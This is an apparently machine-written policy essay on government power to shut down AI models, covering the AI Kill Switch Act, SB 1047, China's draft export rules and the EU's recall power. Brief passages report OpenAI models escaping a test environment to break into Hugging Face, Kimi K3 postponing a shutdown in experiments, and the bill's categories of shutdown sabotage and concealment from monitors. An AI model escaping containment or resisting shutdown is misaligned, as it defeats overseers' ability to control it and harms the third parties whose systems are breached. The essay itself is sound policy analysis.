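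### Who should hold the switch

The June shutdown can be taken as evidence that a government can stop a model in an emergency only if it is hosted. One letter ended every customer's access within hours, and nobody could have done the same to K3 after 27 July. Anthropic objected to the order but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anyone who thinks a very dangerous model is likely to appear has a strong reason to want its weights kept private.

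But the shutdown also depended on where the company was. K3 was a hosted model for eleven days, and even then a letter from Washington would not have stopped Moonshot's service in China. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off, and a government with power over that developer can force it to.

The order also did not clearly make anyone safer. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reports that more than 80 security leaders protested that the order had taken tools away from defenders while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs with the help of an earlier Mythos model. Krikorian argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. The June order is therefore good evidence that a government can switch off a hosted model quickly,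 but weak evidence that doing so removes a danger.

Krikorian mainly objects that the government followed no public rules. It announced no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed, and there was no independent review or way to contest the decision. A government that can withdraw a tool from everyone on these terms could do so for bad reasons or by mistake. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some people abroad responded by calling for greater technological independence. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, but a customer in Paris lost access whatever the motive was.

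Open weights protect against this kind of withdrawal. If a hospital or a university has its own copy, a letter to the developer won't disable it. Outside researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and their access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with a company or a government. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way a user can truly own an AI. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter that summer supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

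CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict American controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives from other countries, even inferior ones. If businesses respond to a shutdown by moving to downloaded models, the next shutdown will affect fewer businesses.

This protection is weaker for people who can't run the model themselves. A small business that uses K3 through an American cloud company can lose access if that company is ordered to stop offering it, much as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Open weights also don't guarantee access to the best models. Astral Codex Ten puts the strongest open-weight models about six months behind the closed ones, and K3 was also well behind in cybersecurity in the joint British and American tests. Someone who needed Fable 5 in June could not have fully replaced it with an open-weight model.

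Having a downloaded copy protects criminals from being cut off, just as it protects researchers. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If those hackers had their own copies, DeepSeek could not have cut them off. The lack of a stated standard in June is mainly a reason to have one. Krikorian himself asks for a public threshold, written reasons and a way to appeal, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a proper framework. Lawmakers took up the problem that summer in the AI Kill Switch Act. But rules restrain a government only if it follows them, so people who distrust their government would still have a reason to keep a copy.

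Astral Codex Ten suggests waiting before restricting open weights. Its writer expects governments to ban them after the first serious harm, and thinks AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism would probably cause smaller disasters before very large ones. But a ban then would mostly affect unpublished models, and the model behind the first disaster would still be in circulation, along with every earlier release. Waiting is reasonable if the first harms reveal roughly how dangerous the existing copies are, but much riskier if better tools or further training can later make those copies far more capable. The writer also acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

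## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's SB 1047

When the US government switched off Anthropic's models in June 2026, it apparently had to use export rules, because no law required AI developers to keep an off-switch or use it on request. Legislators have tried twice to pass such a law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Kill Switch Act has been before the US House of Representatives since July 2026. Both bills deal mainly with instances that a company runs itself, and neither would require a developer to stop copies that other people have downloaded.

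### What California meant by a full shutdown

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The shutdown had to stop the training, but it had to stop the model and all its derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

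The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative". A copy on someone else's machine was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the developer did not have to be able to stop it.

Earlier drafts were less clear about which computers a shutdown had to cover. According to the blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, one draft defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Read literally, that could have meant anybody's computer. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, maintained that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify this. The next draft replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing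 cluster. It also excluded models supplied under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which is how developers usually publish weights.

By June 2024, SB 1047 applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives, and the final text applied it to the model as well. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

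SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. The June draft mentioned only training, so the final version could also have applied to someone running a downloaded model. But it covered only customers using enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill regulated. The smallest cluster in the bill's definition could perform 10^20 operations a second and would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Many people who only want to run a model rent far less computing power.

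### The dispute over open weights, and the veto

Meta still objected, and its state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company was concerned about innovation, particularly open-source innovation. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) likewise argued in June that the bill's impact would differ greatly from what Wiener intended. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the points opponents misrepresented. That seems fair for the final text, though the early wording was easy to misread that way.

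Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about the bill's duties before release. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties would have covered derivatives outside the developer's control. Anyone who fine-tuned a model using enough computing power and more than $10 million would also have become a responsible developer, but removing a model's safeguards can cost a few hundred dollars. The original developer might therefore have had to defend its decision to publish the model if a stranger altered it and caused a disaster.

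From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren's objection that the bill would harm open-source development by extending liability to downstream use. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* adds that broad liability waivers have been key to open-source software's success. Thezvi had the opposite complaint. He agreed that the shutdown duty should end where the developer's control ends, but pointed out that a model with public weights then cannot be shut down, which was the problem the clause was meant to solve.

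Both sides had a point, since developers could not have met a duty to stop other people's copies, but removing that duty meant the bill could make no difference after a model was published.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. He mentioned neither the shutdown clause nor open weights, so the veto is no evidence that the shutdown clause was unworkable. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a weaker version of the clause in its amendments to a later bill, SB 53. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control,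 but would not have had to keep that ability.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face.

The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Each company under the Act would have to keep the technical capability to do four things:

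1. stop inference, so that the model no longer produces output;
2. end users' access to the model;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
4. shut the model down.

According to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would also require the ability to throttle, or slow down, a model. The bill itself only tells the department to consider requiring this, along with ways to disable individual abilities or move dependent services to a backup. It does not define "shut down" or explain how shutting down a model differs from stopping inference.

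The department's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which has to happen outside red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
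- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Some of these are easy to meet. If a deployed model postponed a shutdown to submit its work, as Kimi K3 did in the *ShutdownMod* experiments, a regulator could call that interference with a lawful instruction.

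Yet neither of the two incidents the sponsors cite clearly qualifies under the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's critics could answer that the test was over once the models were inside another company's systems, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. The June order against Anthropic is harder to include, because the report that prompted it described no escape from control and no damage on the scale the bill requires.

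If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A credible risk of an incident is not enough for an order. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency power, although the department could act sooner if it learned of the incident from someone else.

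The company carries out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency, the department would not get its own button or direct access to the company's servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks this by audit, inspection or other means.

Preserving the weights lets investigators find out what went wrong and lets the company restart the model if the department withdraws the order. Because a shutdown under the Act does not destroy the model, the company still has to guard the weights against theft.

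A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report to Congress on what prompted each order. The Act would supply the threshold and the appeal process that Krikorian found missing in June, but it does not require the Secretary to publish the reasons for an order.

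Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the Act could cover would take in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company with $50 billion a year from one model would take in about $137 million a day and might be able to bear even the higher fine for a while.

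### Which companies the Act covers

The Act concerns AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. For such a system, a company becomes a "covered entity" only if it does all of the following:

- it operates the system, or a larger system that incorporates it;
- it offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
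- it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only when a system is above the $100 million threshold and its company is above the $500 million one. It exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* describes the Act as applying to systems above the first threshold and to companies above the second, which a reader could take as two separate ways to qualify.

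The revenue test leaves a gap even for closed models, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so if "the system" means that model alone, the Act could not have applied to it before January 2027, however much it earned in its first months. The department might close this gap by treating successive models as one system or by rewriting the definition.

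The $100 million cost threshold leaves out some well-known open-weight models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and would have reached the threshold only if each hour had cost about $48, many times the usual rental price.

For models above the threshold, what matters is the company's role.

| Company | Could the Act apply? | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that only publishes weights | No | Nothing |
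| Developer that publishes weights and sells hosted access | Yes, with $500 million a year from the model | Its own service |
| Cloud company serving another developer's model | Yes, with $500 million a year from the model | The instances it serves |

A developer that only publishes weights would fail the second test, even if it earned licence fees, ran the model for its own staff and hosted the download page. A download is not much like a programming interface or a hosted service, because the recipient then runs the model without the developer.

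A developer that also sells hosted access can meet all three tests, but the federal bill is unclear about what that developer would have to shut down. It refers only to "such technology", whereas SB 1047 limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. If the federal duty included downloaded copies, the developer could never comply, so the department would presumably confine it to the developer's own service. The department could still expect the developer to publish a warning, since an order includes notifying operators where practicable, but operators could ignore it.

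The Act would apply to a cloud company regardless of who trained the model it serves. An American company earning enough from Kimi K3 would have to be able to stop the instances it serves, even though Moonshot published the weights. But customers can spread across many hosts, each of which may earn too little to be covered. If each of the seven companies that sold access to K3 on its release day earned $400 million a year from it, they would earn a combined $2.8 billion and the Act would cover none of them. A company that only rents out the machines on which a customer installs K3 probably falls outside the Act too. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters did not depend on how much the cluster's operator earned from a particular model.

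### What Lieu says about open weights

On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that the Act as currently written would not affect open-weight models. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), his office quotes him explaining that people take a released model and change whatever they want, so "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models". He called this a difficult problem and did not rule out including open-weight models in an "alert system" later.

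His reason is sound for developers, but his summary is slightly overstated. A cloud company can stop an open-weight model on its own machines as easily as a closed one, and the definition of a covered entity doesn't exclude cloud companies.

The bill also lets the department change who falls under the Act by requiring it to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and every year after that. The department must consider, among other factors, how companies make the weights available, but the clause does not specify how this should affect coverage. The department could bring in companies that only publish weights, or it could exempt hosts that serve open-weight models.

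If the rule required publishers to keep the ability to stop their models, they could comply only by keeping the weights private, because they cannot shut down copies that others run. The rule would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most expensive commercial models. Congress should probably decide on such a ban openly instead of leaving it to an agency's annual revision of definitions. A milder step would be an alert system in which publishers pass on reports of dangerous behaviour and warn the operators they know about, though this would depend on operators choosing to act.

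### Objections to the Act

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use the Act quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing to be safer. Finally, he thinks the Act could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems.

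The first objection is fairly strong, given the 15-day reporting period and the need for a determination that an incident has already happened. But the duty to keep an off-switch could still help, because a company can use the switch without waiting for the government. Thierer supports his worry about innovation with a weaker argument, a comparison to American drone rules. Those rules required years of approvals, whereas the Act requires no approval before a company launches a model.

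Lieu replied similarly, telling CNBC that the bill would not slow down how companies build models and comparing it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's supporters, argues that brakes are the reason cars go fast, and that developers who can reliably stop their systems will win customers in riskier markets. Anthropic's shutdown within hours suggests that the largest hosted services already have most of what the Act requires, so complying would probably take only modest technical work. Neither reply addresses Thierer's point about foreign systems. The Act's treatment of open weights strengthens that point, because the Act would do nothing about a dangerous Chinese model that an American operator had downloaded.

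*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the text on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

Another worry is that attackers could target the kill switch itself. In 2010, legislators proposed an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, but the effort failed, according to Reason, partly because of concerns that it could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that such a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. If hospitals or power companies depend on one model, an attacker who forged a shutdown order or took over the AI company's controls could cut them all off at once.

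The Act would not create one switch for every model, and developers can already switch off the services they host. It might accustom companies to obeying urgent government orders, which forgers could exploit. The Act would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and allow it to require backup systems. It does not specifically require companies to verify orders or protect the switch from intruders, which seems a serious omission.

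Thierer also fears government abuse and thinks any mandatory switch for a communications technology raises free-speech problems. The Act's sponsors respond that it sets out a clear authority and process, so the government would not have to stretch export law as the Commerce Department had to in June. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' plans for kill switches still leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified.

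The Act specifies who must act more clearly than what must be shut off or when. The Secretary of Homeland Security gives the order and the company carries it out. It is uncertain what the order shuts off if copies exist outside the company. The conditions for an order are also unclear, because "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer or operator could describe anything from an escape to an agent that misunderstood its instructions. The response must be proportionate, which limits what the Secretary can order in minor cases, but the Secretary first judges what is proportionate, and the order takes effect before any court reviews it.

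### Whether the exemption rewards publishing weights

If a law binds companies that host a model but not those that only publish one, a developer might publish its weights to escape the law. It would also have to stop selling hosted access or keep its revenue from the model below $500 million a year, because otherwise it would still meet the law's tests.

The exemption is a weak reason for a leading closed developer to publish its weights, because abandoning its hosted service would cost far more than complying with shutdown orders. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from a hosted model and expects one shutdown order every ten years, each lasting 19 days like the one in June. It would lose about $52 million in sales each time, or $5.2 million a year on average. Compliance costs and customers who left for good would add to the loss, but these would have to be enormous before abandoning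 the service made sense.

The incentive is stronger for a company that makes its money from other products, such as chips, advertising or cloud services, because it may gain from a widely used model even if it earns little from hosting it. It could publish the weights and let many smaller companies serve the model, and it would have no duty to be able to stop it. The company probably has stronger commercial reasons to publish, but the Act would give it an additional reason.

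Customer demand may give developers a stronger reason to publish weights than compliance costs do. A business that fears losing a hosted model to a government order has a reason to prefer one it can download. The Act would make such orders more predictable than they were in June, which might reassure some buyers, but it would also make them a permanent possibility. If enough customers switched to downloadable models, developers would have a reason to publish weights even if complying with the Act cost them nothing. This is plausible, but the Act has never been in force and nobody has measured its effect.

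SB 1047 would have created less of this incentive, because a developer had to assess the risk of critical harm whether it hosted the model or published it. Publishing could even have carried more legal risk, since the developer could no longer fix its mistakes. The federal bill does not require this assessment before release. The Act would not apply to a developer that published a model it could not stop, as long as the developer sold no hosted access.

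### Prospects in Congress

The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Their chances may improve in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which proposals should become law, and President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

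The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In principle, the Secretary could use this power before an open-weight developer released its weights, while it still held the only copies, if someone had recognised the danger by then.

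## Control before release: China's draft export rules and the EU's recall power

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it normally holds every copy, so a government can control them all by giving orders to that developer. The Chinese government could give such orders to Chinese developers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see the release of Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. In August, he thought they had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Two months later, two ministries published draft export rules that would partly settle the question.

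### What China's draft would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's account of the proposal, gives the conditions for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any of three conditions:

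- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same figure as in California's SB 1047;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would have met the second condition. A developer could avoid that condition by building a slightly smaller model, but would still need a licence if the model ranked in the top ten. Rankings also change, so a small model that needs a licence this month might not need one next year if ten better models exist by then.

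Other entries depend on what the technology can do or what data the model was trained on. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities if it exceeds set benchmarks. It would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) notes an exception for models that meet several safety conditions and whose training data included no more than 0.1 per cent important data.

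The controls do not cover hosted services, so a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that such customers get the model's answers but not the means to run it themselves. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, treated foreign use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

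| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft | Who could stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Outside the controls | The developer |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available | The developer |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence | The customer |
| Weights published for anyone | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence | Each operator |
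| Weights already public | Outside the controls | Each operator |

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal, although the law firm seems to have written it while the consultation was open. The announcement also requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and that requirement has been in force since 16 October.

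### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

The draft seems to treat the first publication of a restricted model as an export. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that would get automatic licences. The ministry's spokesperson says in the English version, Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, that these exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

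A developer would therefore have to tell the government before publishing a large model, but could normally expect permission at once. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who is unsure what this immediate clearance would mean in practice. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it is harder to define when someone exports a model than when they export a physical item like an ingot of gallium. The ministry also hasn't explained whether officials could refuse an automatic licence if a company's filing alarmed them.

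Akin says the automatic licences are available for restricted technologies, which leaves out prohibited ones. If officials decided that a model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology, its developer probably could not publish the weights. This may be the draft's most important effect on open-weight models, because the other conditions mostly add a filing step. But the exclusion for public technology also covers the prohibited entries, so the rules would not apply to a dangerous model published before they took effect.

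The draft would also require a company to get an ordinary licence to deliver restricted weights to a single foreign customer, but would give it an automatic licence to publish the same weights worldwide. This makes sense as industrial policy, since the ministry wants to support open-source development. But it is backwards as a way of keeping models under control, because officials or the developer could still find a single customer and ask it to stop using the weights.

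The registration rule gives some idea of how this could work. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count licensing a model's weights as one such case. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports a claim by an account linked to China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering within a week and had also completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models. The title's "approval" may be too strong, because registration is separate from licensing. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim register in earlier revisions of the catalogue and sees it as a way for the government to collect data before it decides what to license.

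### What Chinese developers did in the meantime

In July, Alibaba announced that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Ding and Anderson reported that by mid-November Alibaba had unveiled the newest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

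Moonshot, a Chinese company, published K3.1 Pro's weights despite the proposal and the registration rule. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. If so, it has at least as many parameters as K3 and is well above the draft's threshold of two trillion.

The draft may have contributed to the cuts to cyber abilities, but the companies also had other reasons to be careful. Ding and Anderson note that the changes followed the draft, and a model that is worse at attacking computers is less likely to fall under the proposed ban. However, CrowdStrike had reported attacks that used DeepSeek's model in October, and in early November China's economic planning agency said that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. That month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao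 Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Z.AI had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

Alibaba's decision is even harder to attribute to the draft, which offers automatic licences to companies that publish weights. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it may expect to earn more from a model that no competitor can host.

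Alibaba can still patch or withdraw its model. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's abilities before publication, so the change applied to every copy, but operators can now try to reverse it. Reversing it would probably be harder if Moonshot filtered the training data than if it only trained the model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyber offence from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk.

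### Why US export law mostly stops at publication

The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover technology or software that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Weights that anyone can download and pass on normally fit this description. An American developer might therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign company, but not to post them online for everyone. China's draft has a similar oddity, but a Chinese developer would still have to notify the government before posting the weights.

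The US government kept this exclusion when it wrote rules specifically for AI. The Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. An analysis in Just Security cites the framework as one of several AI policies that left out open-source models. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied.

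The exclusion has practical as well as legal reasons. Once the weights are online, a licence requirement would mostly burden people who obey the law, while others could download the file from a foreign site. Just Security makes this point about export controls on open-source models, which it expects to be easy to evade and ineffective. A rule against publishing would also invite a free-speech challenge, as American restrictions on publishing encryption code did in the 1990s.

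Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June order and the debate over K3 suggest where some of those chokepoints might be.

If an American company was about to publish a dangerous model, the Commerce Department could presumably send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. No one has tested whether the letter would legally prevent publication, and publishing the weights would take them outside the rules it was based on. The company would still take a considerable risk by ignoring it.

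After publication, the government can still regulate dealings with the developer and with companies that host the model, as US officials considered doing with Chinese models. Export controls can also limit who gets the chips needed to train and run large models, without any control over the weights.

### The EU's power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that explicitly includes recall. It covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a model's provider, usually its developer, to do any of the following where "necessary and appropriate":

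1. comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
2. reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
3. restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. Although these measures are requests under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

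Providers of open-source models have fewer duties under the Act, but Article 93 still applies to them. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. K3's licence might not qualify for the exemption because it requires some large businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

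The exemption from documentation does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

Some well-known open-weight models fall below the limit. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Even if the chips had run at that speed throughout, the total would have been 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

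### What a recall could require after release

The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means any measure that aims to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. If the Commission ordered the recall of a model after its developer had published the weights, returning the files would achieve nothing if people kept copies, so the recall would have to focus on stopping people from using the weights.

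The developer could start by deleting its own download page and asking Hugging Face and other sites to remove copies and derivatives. It could close its hosted service to European customers. It could ask any cloud companies it had contracts with to stop serving the model in the EU, or end those contracts where the terms allowed. It could warn the customers it knew about and publish a notice for everyone else, explaining the danger and how to delete the model. If the developer could fix the fault, it could also offer a corrected version.

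All of this would be worth doing, especially if most people used the model through a few large hosts, but the developer still could not disable private copies.

The Commission could hardly fine a developer for this failure. A measure has to be necessary and appropriate, and the fines are for providers that break the rules deliberately or negligently. The definition of recall for AI systems also refers to a measure's aim, which suggests that a provider could comply by making a serious effort even if copies survived. A developer that refused to delete its download page would be in a much weaker position. The Commission might also ask why a developer had published the model without planning for a recall, although the Act doesn't forbid publishing weights just because a recall would be incomplete.

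National authorities can reach some copies that the developer can't. If an AI system presents a risk, they can order the company responsible for it to withdraw or recall it. A hospital's software supplier could have to remove the model from its product. People running the weights on their own computers would be much harder to find, and operators outside the EU could carry on as before. A foreign developer with no business in the EU might also ignore the order, since the Commission would struggle to collect a fine.

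The Commission's power would be far more effective if used before a model's weights are published. The Act gives the Commission some warning by requiring providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because it may be harder to make the provider comply after release.

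However, the Act does not make the provider wait for the Commission's approval, so a developer could notify the Commission and publish the weights before anyone there had evaluated the model. A short compulsory delay would help, since the British and American institutes needed less than eleven days for their preliminary tests of K3. But it would be useful only if somebody had the authority to extend it when the results were bad.

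### Releasing a model by degrees

Governments and developers have options between keeping a model secret and letting everyone download it. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends that developers make a model more open only as they show that it is safe. National AI safety institutes would set safety thresholds and describe how to test models against them. Most existing models might pass and stay freely available. The report suggests two kinds of limited access for models that exceed the thresholds but are valuable to science.

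The first is verified access, in which only approved researchers can download the weights. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. The second is a sandbox, a closed environment in which researchers can work with the model without getting the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly proposes three tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed.

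A sandbox leaves the developer with much more control than verified access does, because the developer or another host can still end every session. With verified access, each researcher has a copy, so a single leak can make the model public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. If a developer approves 500 researchers and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. Background checks can reduce the risk per person, but every additional researcher raises the total. Verified access is therefore a reasonable way to slow a model's spread, but it is poorly suited to models that must never become public.

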